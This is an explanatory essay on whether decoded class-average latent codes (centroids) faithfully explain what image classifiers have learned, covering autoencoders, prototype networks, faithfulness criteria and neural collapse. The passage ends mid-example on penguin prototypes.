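# Decoded latent centroids as explanations of what a model has learned

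## Latent codes, decoders and class averages

A decoded centroid is an image that represents a whole class of inputs. To make one, researchers run many examples of the class through a neural network, collect the list of numbers the network uses to represent each example, average the lists, and use a decoder network to turn the average back into an image. If the examples are scans of handwritten threes, the result is a synthetic image of a three. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) describes this averaging as one way to get a representative input for a class, meaning an input that reliably leads to a given output. Researchers use such images to explain what a model has learned about a class. How well the images do this depends a good deal on which network produced the lists and which network decoded the average, and papers differ on both.

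### From an image to a code and back

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and outputs the resulting list. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's output is close to the desired output. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. The earlier layers produce intermediate descriptions of the input, and any of these can serve as a latent code, which is the list of numbers that represents an input at a chosen layer. The encoder f is the part of the model that turns an input x into its code, z = f(x). A decoder g is a network trained to turn a code back into an input, such as an image.

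A scan of a handwritten 3, 28 pixels by 28 with a grey value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, is stored as a list of 784 numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a four-layer encoder for such digits in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. The first three layers produce grids of 14×14, 7×7 and 4×4 cells with 32 numbers in each cell, so the description at first gets longer (6,272 numbers after one layer). The fourth produces a 2×2 grid with 10 numbers per cell. These 40 numbers, each between 0 and 1, are the latent code of this particular 3. An individual number need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as slant or stroke width. The decoder turns the 40 numbers into a 28×28 image.

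An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder that learn together to reproduce inputs. Eddahmani, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representation via Auto-Encoding*, define its training as a search for the f and g that make the reconstruction g(f(x)) differ as little as possible from x. A common measure of the difference is the squared error, averaged over the n training images:

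(1/n) Σ ‖g(f(x_i)) − x_i‖²

If every pixel of the reconstructed 3 is off by 0.1, its summed squared error is 784 × 0.1² = 7.84. This calculation doesn't use the label "3", so a plain autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the scans, and the tilt of the pen stroke helps as much as any feature that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) changes what the encoder puts out. For each of the 40 numbers it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and during training the decoder receives a random draw, z = μ + σξ, where ξ is standard normal noise. The loss also gains a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a standard normal one. For a single number of the code it comes to

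½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

and this is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. The noise forces the decoder to cope with a small cloud of points around each code, and the KL term pulls the clouds towards a common centre, so that they overlap. In practice this means that points between two codes tend to decode to something image-like, whereas an ordinary autoencoder never had to draw anything there. A weight β on the KL term sets the balance. A larger β gives a smoother latent space, as Vanbrabant and colleagues note, and poorer reconstructions.

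### Averaging a class

The centroid of class k is the arithmetic mean of the codes of its n_k inputs:

c_k = (1/n_k) Σ f(x_i), summed over the inputs x_i of class k

The decoded centroid is g(c_k), the image the decoder produces from c_k. (For a VAE, f(x) here usually means the vector of means μ, without the noise.) If a data set holds 5,500 threes, each of the forty numbers in their centroid is the average of the numbers at that position in the 5,500 codes. Two threes whose first numbers are 0.2 and 0.8 add as much to the average as two whose first numbers are both 0.5, so the centroid doesn't show how spread out the class was. The decoder processes c_k as it would the code of a scan, although c_k is very probably not the code of any scan.

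Decoding the mean code differs from averaging the pixels of the 5,500 scans. If the decoder were linear, g(z) = Wz + b, decoding the mean code would give exactly the mean of the 5,500 reconstructions, and averaging in latent space would gain very little. Real decoders are nonlinear, so the decoded centroid can look sharper than a pixel average or otherwise different from it, and how different depends on the decoder.

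Papers use "centroid" and "prototype" inconsistently. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) defines the centroid as the mean of a class in the space of some network layer, and treats "prototype" as a synonym. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019), the prototype is the average of only the K nearest examples of a class. Li and colleagues use the word for a learned vector that training keeps close to the code of a real example. It is safer to use "prototype" for any point in latent space that stands for a class or part of one, and "centroid" only for the plain mean.

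"Class" is also ambiguous, because the x_i can be either the inputs that people labelled as threes or the inputs that the model classifies as threes. The two sets differ where the model makes mistakes, and those are often the cases people want explained.

### Which network the picture could be about

Sometimes the codes come from a separate autoencoder. A researcher who wants to explain a classifier trains an autoencoder on the same images and does all the averaging and decoding inside it. For example, LAPEX, an interactive tool by Vanbrabant and colleagues, lets a user pick a point in a VAE's latent space, decodes it, and reports which class the separate classifier assigns to the decoded image. The classifier's weights play no part in producing the image. If a different classifier trained on the same data were used, the decoded centroid of the images labelled as threes would stay the same,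 and only the class assigned to it could change. So the picture could reflect the data set and the autoencoder, but it bears on the classifier only through the assigned class. Vanbrabant and colleagues write that the VAE "is not a faithful representation of the classifier's decision space" and recommend it for forming hypotheses.

Fitting a decoder to a frozen classifier gets closer to the model. The researcher treats the output of one of the trained classifier's layers as the code and trains a decoder to reconstruct the original images from it, leaving the classifier's weights fixed. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) does this for the codes of single images, and the same decoder can be applied to the average of a class's codes. The classifier's layers up to that point act as the encoder, so the decoded picture could reflect what the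 chosen layer holds. But the decoder also learned from the images what inputs usually look like, and the classifier doesn't use the decoder. The layer may also carry a good deal of information that later layers ignore.

Some networks, such as the digit network of Li and colleagues, classify by distance to prototypes and have their own decoder. A decoded prototype in such a network shows a point used in the network's computation, so it could help explain the decision itself. But the prototypes in Li and colleagues' network are learned vectors, and the class average need not coincide with any of them.

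Work in biology and medicine often combines a VAE with a classifier that takes the VAE's code as input. In *A deep learning approach for morphological feature extraction based on variational auto-encoder* (2023), Tsutsumi, Saito and colleagues trained the two jointly on images of jawbones, mostly from primates, using a code of three numbers and weights of 0.9 on the VAE's loss and 0.1 on the classification error. In *Learning Interpretable Anatomical Features Through Deep Generative Models* (2018), a small network predicts disease from a code of 64 numbers for the shape of a heart. Because the classifier works from the encoder's code, a decoded picture could show information available to the classifier, but it would not establish which parts of that information the classifier uses. Here too, the decoder plays no part in the prediction.

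### A case from cancer imaging

Keel, Quyn and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological staging clinical decision support model for rectal cancer lymph node metastasis*, used class averages to interpret a model of this mixed kind. The model was meant to predict from MRI scans, before surgery, whether rectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Using scans from 458 patients at a hospital trust in Leeds, they trained a VAE, without diagnoses, to compress blocks of 32×32×4 values around single nodes into codes of 432 numbers. They then froze the VAE and trained a classifier on its codes, direct measurements of each node's size, border and texture, and the patient's clinical data. The version with this VAE reached an area under the curve of 0.81 in cross-validation (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

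To see what the codes contained, Keel and colleagues formed two centroids. One averaged the codes of nodes that the model scored at 0.33 or lower and that came from patients whose pathology was negative. The other averaged those with a score of 0.66 or higher and positive pathology. Subtracting one centroid from the other gives a direction in latent space,

v = c_high − c_low

and they added this direction in half steps to the code of a real node, z + 0.5v, z + v and onwards, and decoded every stop. In the two examples they print, the node grows, its signal becomes more uneven and its border more ragged, while the background stays put. The probability of malignancy appears beside each image. Keel and colleagues conclude that the latent space has "disentangled malignant characteristics" of lymph nodes.

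The images match what radiologists look for, which is some evidence that the codes carry this information. It is less clear how much the images reveal about the classifier. The model's own scores helped to sort the nodes into the two groups, so one would roughly expect the probability to rise from one average to the other. The classifier also receives size, border and texture as separate measurements, and it could rely on those more than on the code. The decoder is approximate even for real nodes, and its reconstructions average 0.57 on a similarity index where 1 is a perfect match. It drew a set of positions along the line between two centroids, starting from a real patient's node. Keel and colleagues did not show decoded images of the centroids themselves, and they leave explanations by prototype to future work.

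### Feature attribution

Feature attribution, the more familiar way to explain an image classifier, involves no decoder. It scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's output. For the handwritten 3, that means up to 784 scores, one per pixel, which form a saliency map when drawn over the scan. Some methods use the gradient, the rate at which the score for "3" changes when one pixel changes slightly. Others alter the input and measure the effect on the output. If the probability of "3" falls sharply when a patch of the scan is covered, the patch mattered. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of one input, and SHAP divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Tsutsumi and colleagues ran an attribution method called Score-CAM on their jawbone model, and the maps highlighted the bony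 projections where chewing muscles attach. Such maps mark places in an existing image, but they don't show what a jaw of that family looks like in general. Decoded centroids are attractive because they seem to show this.

### Two readings of the same picture

Suppose the decoded centroid of the threes is a clean, slightly soft 3 with two even bowls. One can read this image as showing structure the model has learned. On this reading, the encoder gathered the threes in one region because it picked up what they share. Averaging their codes cancels the quirks of individual scans, such as a shaky hand or a heavy pen, and the decoder turns what remains into an image people can inspect. In *Explainable Anatomical Shape Analysis through Deep Hierarchical Generative Models*, Biffi and colleagues (2019) take this view of their own model, which separates healthy from remodelled hearts using codes that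 a decoder can turn back into anatomy. They write that being able to visualise the variation in those codes makes the classification task "transparent".

The same 3 can also be a smoothed artefact. An average removes whatever differs between the scans, including details on which the classifier may depend. The decoder smooths too. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) derives that a decoder trained on squared error does best by returning, for each code, the conditional mean, which is the probability-weighted average of all the inputs compatible with that code. The even bowls would then come from two rounds of averaging and from a decoder trained on thousands of threes. Schneider and Vlachos warn that a viewer who doesn't know how such decoders distort may attribute the distortion to the model under study. If the outline is learned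 structure, it should change when the codes come from a model that has learned something else about threes. If it is an artefact, almost any model whose codes still identify the digit as a three would yield much the same picture.

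## What it would mean for a decoded centroid to be faithful

A clean decoded 3 will convince most people that the network has learned what threes look like, whether or not the network works that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. They write about models that process text, but the definitions also fit images. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this could be the worst case.

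Asking experts whether a decoded centroid looks right therefore only tests plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a test. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The lymph nodes that Keel and colleagues decoded are plausible because they match what radiologists look for, but that match doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

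Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn", because any explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is. A measure of degree suits decoded centroids, since the average of 5,500 threes replaces 220,000 numbers with 40 and must leave a great deal out.

### Faithful to which claim

Later the same year, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the two authors judged the requirement itself "vague and incomplete" and recast faithfulness as accurately attributing causes to the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, attribute the vagueness to the lack of a definite claim whose accuracy can be judged. A list of important words, for example, doesn't come with such a claim.

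Take a film review that contains the words "superb" and "excellent", either of which is enough for a model to rate the review as positive with a score of 0.95. An explanation picks out "superb" alone. Two common measures of faithfulness are:

sufficiency = score on the full text − score on the selected words alone

comprehensiveness = score on the full text − score on the text without the selected words

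Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both come to 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, which is a very good score for sufficiency, where lower is better, and a very bad one for comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The explanation is accurate if it means that "superb" is enough for the prediction, but inaccurate if it means that the prediction depends on "superb". Shanklin and colleagues express eight such measures in a common mathematical form and conclude that the choice among them has to depend on what people use the explanation for. They discuss explanations that score or select parts of a single input, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a picture of a whole class, which contains no statement.

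Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes prediction as the proxy. On this view, an explanation is faithful if people predict the model's answers to similar inputs more accurately with it than without it. For the decoded 3, one could show people threes with a closed lower bowl or a missing top stroke and ask whether the classifier will still answer "3". People already know what threes look like, so the decoded picture may not improve their predictions.

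### Summary, use and rendering

Someone who says "this picture shows what the model has learned about threes" could be making any of three claims, each of which can be false while the other two are true. The summary claim is that the centroid fairly represents the codes the encoder gives to members of the class. The use claim is that the model's decision depends on what the centroid represents, so that moving a code towards or away from the centroid changes the output of the layers after the encoder. The rendering claim is that the decoder adds nothing to the picture that isn't in the centroid.

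The use claim could easily fail in a model like that of Keel and colleagues, whose classifier takes direct measurements of each lymph node as input along with the node's code. If training had set every weight on the code to zero, the codes of malignant nodes might still lie close together, and the decoder might still turn their average into an accurate picture of a typical malignant node, but that picture would have no bearing on any prediction.

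Šekrst and Geld (2026) analyse a related problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A natural language autoencoder, a method from the AI company Anthropic, turns a language model's internal list of numbers, or state, into an English description, and a second network turns the description back into numbers. Training scores each description by how well the second network can recover the original list from it. Šekrst and Geld consider a description that names the words which activate a state, such as "sorry", and then describes the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to identify the state. Replacing the interpretation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the recovered numbers. A good score therefore shows that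 the description identifies the state, but not that it is right about what the state does. To find that out, researchers have to change the state and watch the output. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Much the same applies to images. A decoder that reproduces scans well from their codes shows only that the codes identify the scans. The classifier may use very little of the information in the codes.

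Agreement between two models' answers doesn't settle the use claim either. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) explains a language model's classifications with a simpler surrogate model that compares sentences with prototypes. The surrogate gave the same answer as the language model 89.6% of the time on average, ranging from about 70% to nearly 99% across the tabulated models and data sets. This is one of the paper's seven measures of faithfulness, and most of the others measure the effect of removing or restoring sentences. On its own, agreement is weak evidence about the language model's reasons, because two systems can reach the same answer in different ways, and the surrogate's prototypes start out as averages in the latent space of a separate text encoder.

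The rendering claim can fail even when the summary and use claims hold. Suppose a classifier converts every photograph to greyscale before its first layer. Its codes for school buses lie close together, and it classifies by distance to the nearest centroid. A researcher then trains a decoder on the original colour photographs, where the buses are yellow. The decoded centroid will be a yellow bus, and a viewer would probably conclude that the model had learned that school buses are yellow. But the classifier has no information about colour, and the yellow comes entirely from the decoder's training data. Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness. Šekrst and Geld report that the autoencoders' descriptions include invented details, because the network that writes them is a full language model and can make inferences that go beyond the numbers it received.

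### Sevens with and without a crossbar

The summary claim fails when a class contains two separate kinds of member. For example, some people write a 7 with a short bar across the stem and others don't. Suppose half the sevens in a data set have the bar and one number in the code records it, with 0.3 for a plain seven and 0.7 for a crossed one. The centroid has 0.5 at that position. If the decoder draws no bar at 0.3, a full bar at 0.7 and an even fade in between, the decoded centroid will have a half-dark bar, which no seven in the data set has. If only a tenth of the sevens were crossed, the average would be 0.34 and the bar would have a tenth of its full darkness. The bar's darkness reflects how common crossbars are, but a viewer will naturally take it as part of what a seven looks like.

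Use and rendering can both hold here. A classifier that assigns each scan to the class with the nearest centroid uses exactly this point in its computation, and the decoder has drawn what the point contains. One could defend even the summary claim on the grounds that the mean is the single point c with the smallest average squared distance to the codes,

(1/n_k) Σ ‖f(x_i) − c‖²

and so no other single point would do better. That's correct, but it doesn't make the centroid typical. Every seven is 0.2 away from it on the crossbar number alone.

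Two classes can have the same centroid and spread but differently distributed codes, so telling them apart requires looking at the distribution itself. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* pairs each centroid with a class radius, which measures the variance of the codes around it. On the crossbar number, the standard deviation of these sevens is 0.2. Another class could have the same average, 0.5, and the same standard deviation, but with values that follow a bell curve. About 38% of its members would then lie within 0.1 of the average, while none of the sevens do.

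One remedy is to compute several averages per class. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) does this with k-means, a procedure that sorts codes into a chosen number of groups so that each code lies close to its group's average. These averages are more likely to be close to real data. With two groups, the sevens should give one average at 0.3 and another at 0.7, and the decoder would draw a plain seven and a crossed one. But someone has to choose the number of groups, and with that number set to two, k-means would split the bell-shaped class as well. Wei and colleagues illustrate each prototype with the nearest real sentence from the training data instead of decoding it. For the sevens, this method would show a real digit with a full bar or none. It removes the decoder's contribution, but it doesn't show that the average lies in a gap between two groups.

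### Smoothing as an idealisation

A decoded centroid with a half-dark crossbar misrepresents every seven. But falsehoods can be useful in science, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that falsehood alone shouldn't count against explanations of AI models. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet physicists use it to explain how gases behave. Philosophers call such an intentional distortion an idealisation. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distortion placed a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

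Sullivan separates the two cases using the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome under study. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Physicists can confirm this by adding the interactions back term by term and finding that each term contributes less and less. Sullivan discusses the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that attribution methods such as LIME are idealisations of this type. They simplify the model, pick out the features that make a difference and focus on one causal pattern among many. One could defend the smoothing in a decoded centroid in the same way, as a deliberate removal of quirks that don't matter.

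The defence needs a stated purpose. Smoothing may be harmless if the aim is to see why typical sevens count as sevens, and harmful if the aim is to find out why the model misreads some of them. It also needs a known omission. For the averaging step this is easy to supply, because what the centroid leaves out of scan i is the residual

r_i = f(x_i) − c_k

and anyone with the codes can compute it. What the decoder leaves out is harder to pin down.

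Finally, one has to check that the omission doesn't matter. Sullivan's elimination rule requires the model's decision to stay the same when one removes any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. To apply this rule to a centroid, one feeds the code c_k + t·r_i to the later layers of the model, shrinks the residual r_i by lowering t from 1 to 0, and sees whether the decision changes.

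Suppose the later layers use only the crossbar number z to decide between 7 and 1, and the log-odds of "7" are 10(z − 0.4). A crossed seven has log-odds of 3, which is a 95% probability of being a 7. A plain seven has log-odds of −1 and a probability of 27%, so the model classifies it as a 1. The centroid has log-odds of 1 and a probability of 73%, so the model classifies it correctly. Someone who checked only the centroid would miss that the model misclassifies every plain seven. The elimination test reveals this because the decision on a plain seven flips from 1 to 7 as its residual shrinks. If the model ignored crossbars, shrinking that part of the residual would change nothing, and the half-dark bar would be an acceptable distortion when explaining why the model classifies sevens as sevens.

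Sullivan concludes that established methods often fall short of this demanding standard. She knew of no experiment that tested LIME or SHAP for elimination. A simpler test is whether the explanation gives the same output as the model on every input, and the best method in one comparison only approached 85% agreement. She suggests that several simplified models together might succeed where one fails, much as chemists use two theories of bonding with incompatible assumptions. For the sevens, this could mean showing the average plain seven and the average crossed seven beside the overall average. Such a set needs a rule for weighing conflicting pictures, and too many explanations can confuse people.

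One objection to the whole defence is that nobody intended the smoothing. The people who formulated the gas law chose to ignore interactions, whereas a decoder's blur is mostly a by-product of how it learned. I don't think this objection is decisive, because a researcher can check an accidental distortion and then adopt it deliberately. But the researcher still has to check it, and Sullivan warns against declaring success just by calling the distortion an idealisation.

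A more serious problem is that viewers may not know where a decoded centroid is inaccurate. The gas law works partly because its users know where it departs from the truth. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people tend to overtrust explanations and rely too heavily on systems that seem transparent, and they demonstrate this in a user study. A half-dark crossbar at least looks odd, but the two even bowls of a decoded 3 look natural, so nothing prompts the viewer to ask what is missing. A caption could state the omission, and Sullivan's framework requires evaluating how an explanation reaches its users. But if the purpose were to show what the classifier had learned about buses, even a good caption wouldn't make the yellow bus faithful, because its colour would misrepresent what the classifier had learned.

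People may also want to learn about the world from the picture, such as what cancer does to a lymph node. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not establish this. Accuracy is measured by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its answers in the way the disease produces its effects. Oh and Jin allow that such explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work, which is close to the use Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend for their decoded images. But such a suggestion needs support from outside the model, such as existing theory or a test on the phenomenon itself, before it counts as a serious hypothesis.

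## Whether the model's decision uses the centroid

The claim that a model's decision uses the centroid is easiest to defend for a network that classifies by distance to prototypes, because the prototypes are part of the calculation that produces the answer. The clearest case is the digit network of Li and colleagues, who write that its explanations are "loyal to what the network actually computes". They note that fitting an explanation to a finished model can easily produce several convincing accounts of a decision, none of them correct. But the prototypes in their network are learned vectors rather than class averages, so the claim that a model uses true class averages needs a separate argument.

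### A layer of distances

The network compares the code z of a scan with 15 stored vectors, p_1 to p_15, each with 40 numbers like z. These start at random positions and move during training. A prototype layer computes the squared distance from z to each vector, and the next layer computes a weighted sum of the 15 distances for every digit k:

score of k = Σ_j w_kj ‖z − p_j‖²

Because distance measures dissimilarity, a prototype that stands for threes needs a large negative weight for the digit 3, so that scans far from it lose much of their score for 3. In the simplest version of this design, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so the network assigns each scan to the class with the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues let the network learn the weights because researchers usually don't know in advance how many prototypes a class needs.

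The model computes its scores from these distances alone, so two scans with the same 15 distances get the same probabilities, however different they look. The model's decision therefore uses the 15 vectors by construction.

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

E + 0.05 R + 0.05 R₁ + 0.05 R₂

E penalises the network for giving the correct digit a low probability, and R is the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error. The other two terms tie the prototypes to the data:

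R₁ = (1/15) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − f(x_i)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖f(x_i) − p_j‖²

R₁ pulls each prototype towards the code of the nearest training scan. R₂ pulls the code of each scan towards the nearest prototype.

Li and colleagues tested R₁ and R₂ by leaving them out of a similar network for pictures of cars and looking at the decoded prototypes. Without R₁, the prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without R₂, some were almost alike and the set didn't cover the range of the data. Li and colleagues conclude that R₁ makes the prototypes meaningful and that R₂ keeps the explanations faithful. But a network trained without R₁ still classifies by distance to its prototypes, so it uses the vectors behind its unrecognisable pictures just as much. R₁ mainly makes the pictures recognisable, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

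The digit network classified 99.22% of 10,000 test scans correctly. Accuracy was 99.24% when Li and colleagues replaced the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same size, and 99.23% when they also removed the decoder and changed the non-linear function. The differences are only one or two scans, so using prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this task. This result is not evidence that the ordinary networks use anything like prototypes.

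### The prototype that looks like a 2

The learned weights show how the network uses each prototype. For 14 of the 15, the most negative weight belongs to the digit that the decoded picture resembles. The exception decodes to a 2, but its weight for the digit 2 is −2.69, compared with −4.14 for 8 and −4.82 for 7. Li and colleagues describe this prototype as shared by the three digits. Covering the tail of the decoded 2 makes it look like a 7, and joining two of its ends makes it look like an 8.

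This prototype's largest weight is positive, 4.95 for the digit 9. Suppose a scan's code moves so that its squared distance to the prototype falls by 1 while the other 14 distances stay the same. The score for 2 rises by 2.69 and the score for 7 rises by 4.82, while the score for 9 changes most, falling by 4.95. The odds of 7 against 2 therefore grow by a factor of e^2.13, or about 8.4, even though the code has moved towards a prototype that looks like a 2. The network does use this vector, but someone who saw only its picture would be wrong about what the network uses it for.

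Reading the decoded prototypes one at a time causes another problem. Three of them decode to a 6, with differently shaped loops, and Li and colleagues suggest that they represent different writing habits. They also show a test scan of a 6 whose code lies much closer to one of the three than to the other two, and they take this as a sign that the model captures subtle differences within the class. But a weighted sum of squared distances can always be rewritten as

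Σ_j w_j ‖z − p_j‖² = S ‖z − m‖² + constant

where S is the sum of the weights and m is the weighted average of the prototypes. The weights of the three sixes for the digit 6 are −11.12, −10.56 and −11.20. Apart from a constant, their joint contribution to the score for 6 is the same as that of a single prototype at their weighted average with a weight of −32.88. It makes no difference to this score which of the three sixes a scan is closest to, as long as its distance from their average stays the same. It can matter for other digits, because there the three weights differ more. For the digit 0 they are −5.52, 0.56 and −0.18.

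The sevens with and without a crossbar make the consequence easier to see. Suppose one prototype has 0.3 at the crossbar position (a plain seven), another has 0.7 (a crossed one), and both have a weight of −1 for the digit 7. Their contribution to the score for 7 is

−(z − 0.3)² − (z − 0.7)² = −2(z − 0.5)² − 0.08

which is highest at z = 0.5, where the decoder draws a half-dark bar. The network's prototypes decode to two realistic sevens, while this part of its score favours a seven that looks like neither. In a network of this type, the unrealistic average can be closer to what the decision uses than the realistic prototypes are.

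Schneider and Vlachos compared some decoded prototypes with their own reconstructions and found that the prototypes looked like particular samples rather than averages. The decoded 7 had several small, uncommon marks. A handbag from the version trained on clothing had a clearly shorter handle than the average among about 100 bags they inspected. They judged this by eye, but R₁ would be expected to have this effect because it pulls each prototype towards a single code rather than the class mean. Schneider and Vlachos also note that decisions depend on combinations of prototypes. For example, a red pullover might resemble both a red T-shirt prototype and a black pullover prototype, and both matches could contribute to the answer "pullover".

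### Prototypes pulled towards averages

A different formula for similarity avoids the averaging. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, build a classifier around a variational autoencoder and give each class five or ten learned prototypes, which the decoder can turn into images. The classifier computes weighted sums of similarities, and the similarity between a code and a prototype at distance d is

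ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a small positive number. This is very high close to the prototype and drops steeply with distance. With ε = 0.0001, the plain and crossed sevens at 0.3 and 0.7 give a total similarity of 11.2 to a code that coincides with either of them, but only 6.5 to a code halfway between. If both prototypes have the same positive weight for 7, each decoded picture shows a point where the score really peaks.

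ProtoVAE's prototypes are also closer to class averages than those of Li and colleagues. ProtoVAE's loss pulls each code towards the prototypes of its own class instead of towards one common centre, and it also pulls the prototypes towards the codes. With a single prototype φ per class, this part of the loss would contain the average of ‖μ_i − φ‖² over the members of the class, which is smallest when φ is the centroid. Gautam and colleagues warn that several prototypes might all collapse to the centre of the class, so they add a penalty that keeps them apart. Each prototype is therefore drawn towards a weighted average of the codes of its class, in which the codes most similar to it count most, although the classification loss and the penalty also move it.

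ProtoVAE classified handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary classifier with the same encoder. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, ProtoVAE reached 84.6% and the ordinary classifier 83.9%. On photographs of house numbers, ProtoVAE reached 92.2% and the ordinary classifier 92.3%.

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2024) calls a prototype "ghosted" if it is never the most similar one for any training image. ProtoVAE had no ghosted prototypes on handwritten digits, but about 64% were ghosted on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. ProtoVAE's classifier still receives the similarity to a ghosted prototype, so the prototype may still influence the decision, but its decoded picture may represent a region of the latent space with few or no real images.

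### Putting class averages into a trained network

The 2024 paper also describes KMEx, a method that keeps a trained classifier's encoder but replaces its final layer with true averages. For each class, it runs k-means on the codes of the training images and stores the group averages, usually five. A new image gets the class of the nearest stored average. With one average per class, this is nearest-centroid classification.

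Gautam and colleagues applied KMEx to a standard image classifier, ResNet34, on seven data sets. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original model's on all of them. On CIFAR-10, it was 85.3% with KMEx and 85.6% without. But models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. The two versions misclassified 14.7% and 14.4% of the images, so they would disagree on 29.1% if they never misclassified the same image. Gautam and colleagues say that KMEx produces another model, whose predictions depend on prototypes that the original didn't have. The fact that the use claim is true of the new model therefore doesn't make it true of the original.

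Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017 for recognising a class from a handful of examples, use true centroids in their decisions. They average the codes of each class's examples and classify new inputs by their distance to these averages, and the encoder is trained with this rule. But nothing in the training requires a centroid to correspond to a realistic input, and Li and colleagues remark that pictures of such prototypes generally won't resemble natural images.

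### When an ordinary classifier behaves like a nearest-centroid rule

An ordinary classifier stores no centroids, but its answers may still match those of a nearest-centroid rule. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described one way this can happen, which they called neural collapse. Late in supervised training, the codes that go into the final layer gather more tightly around their class means, the means spread as far apart as possible, and the final layer approaches a nearest-mean rule. If this process finished, every training image of a class would have the same code, which would be the centroid.

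*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* points out that many current models don't meet the conditions for collapse, because their training often stops early or doesn't use class labels, and that their codes still vary a good deal within each class. The class radius here is the typical distance of a class's codes from their centroid, divided by the centroid's length. It would be 0 under complete collapse. In DINOv3 ViT-7B, a large image model trained without labels, it averages 1.5, so a typical code is further from its centroid than the centroid is from the origin.

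Centroids can still distinguish classes well in such models. The researchers kept the weights of 36 trained image, audio and language models fixed, scaled the centroids to the same length, and classified each code by its dot product with every centroid. A linear classifier trained on the same codes was more accurate by an average of 4.7 percentage points for image models, 6.3 for language models that predict the next word, 8.8 for audio models and 12.1 for language models that fill in missing words.

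Three of the 15 image models had learned from labelled images, and these had the three smallest gaps: −0.5, −0.1 and 1.6 points. This is roughly what we would expect from neural collapse, though three models is a small sample. The researchers trained the linear classifier themselves, so they did not compare the centroids with the final layer that a model would use for its own decisions. The results show that the codes are arranged so that a classifier could use the centroids, but not whether a given model does.

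An experiment in the same paper shows how much centroids leave out even when they are used. With DINOv3 ViT-7B and 1,000 classes of photographs, the centroid method was right 85.5% of the time. The researchers then rotated each class's residuals together in a random direction. Accuracy rose to 100%, although every centroid stayed in place and every code stayed at the same distance from its centroid.

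So the errors came from the directions in which the codes varied. Leopards, for example, varied towards the centroids of snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. The competition involves few classes, and the researchers needed only the six strongest rivals of each class to come within 3% of the accuracy for all 1,000. Since the rotation doesn't move the centroids, a decoder would produce the same 1,000 pictures before and after it. The pictures therefore wouldn't help identify which photographs the classifier gets wrong, even though the classifier compares each code only with the centroids.

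### The same explanation for different predictions

A prototype can contribute to a decision without being enough to determine it. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows this for ProtoPNet, a network whose prototypes come from parts of training images. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by listing the prototypes that best match the image, and the user decides how many to list.

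In their worked example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

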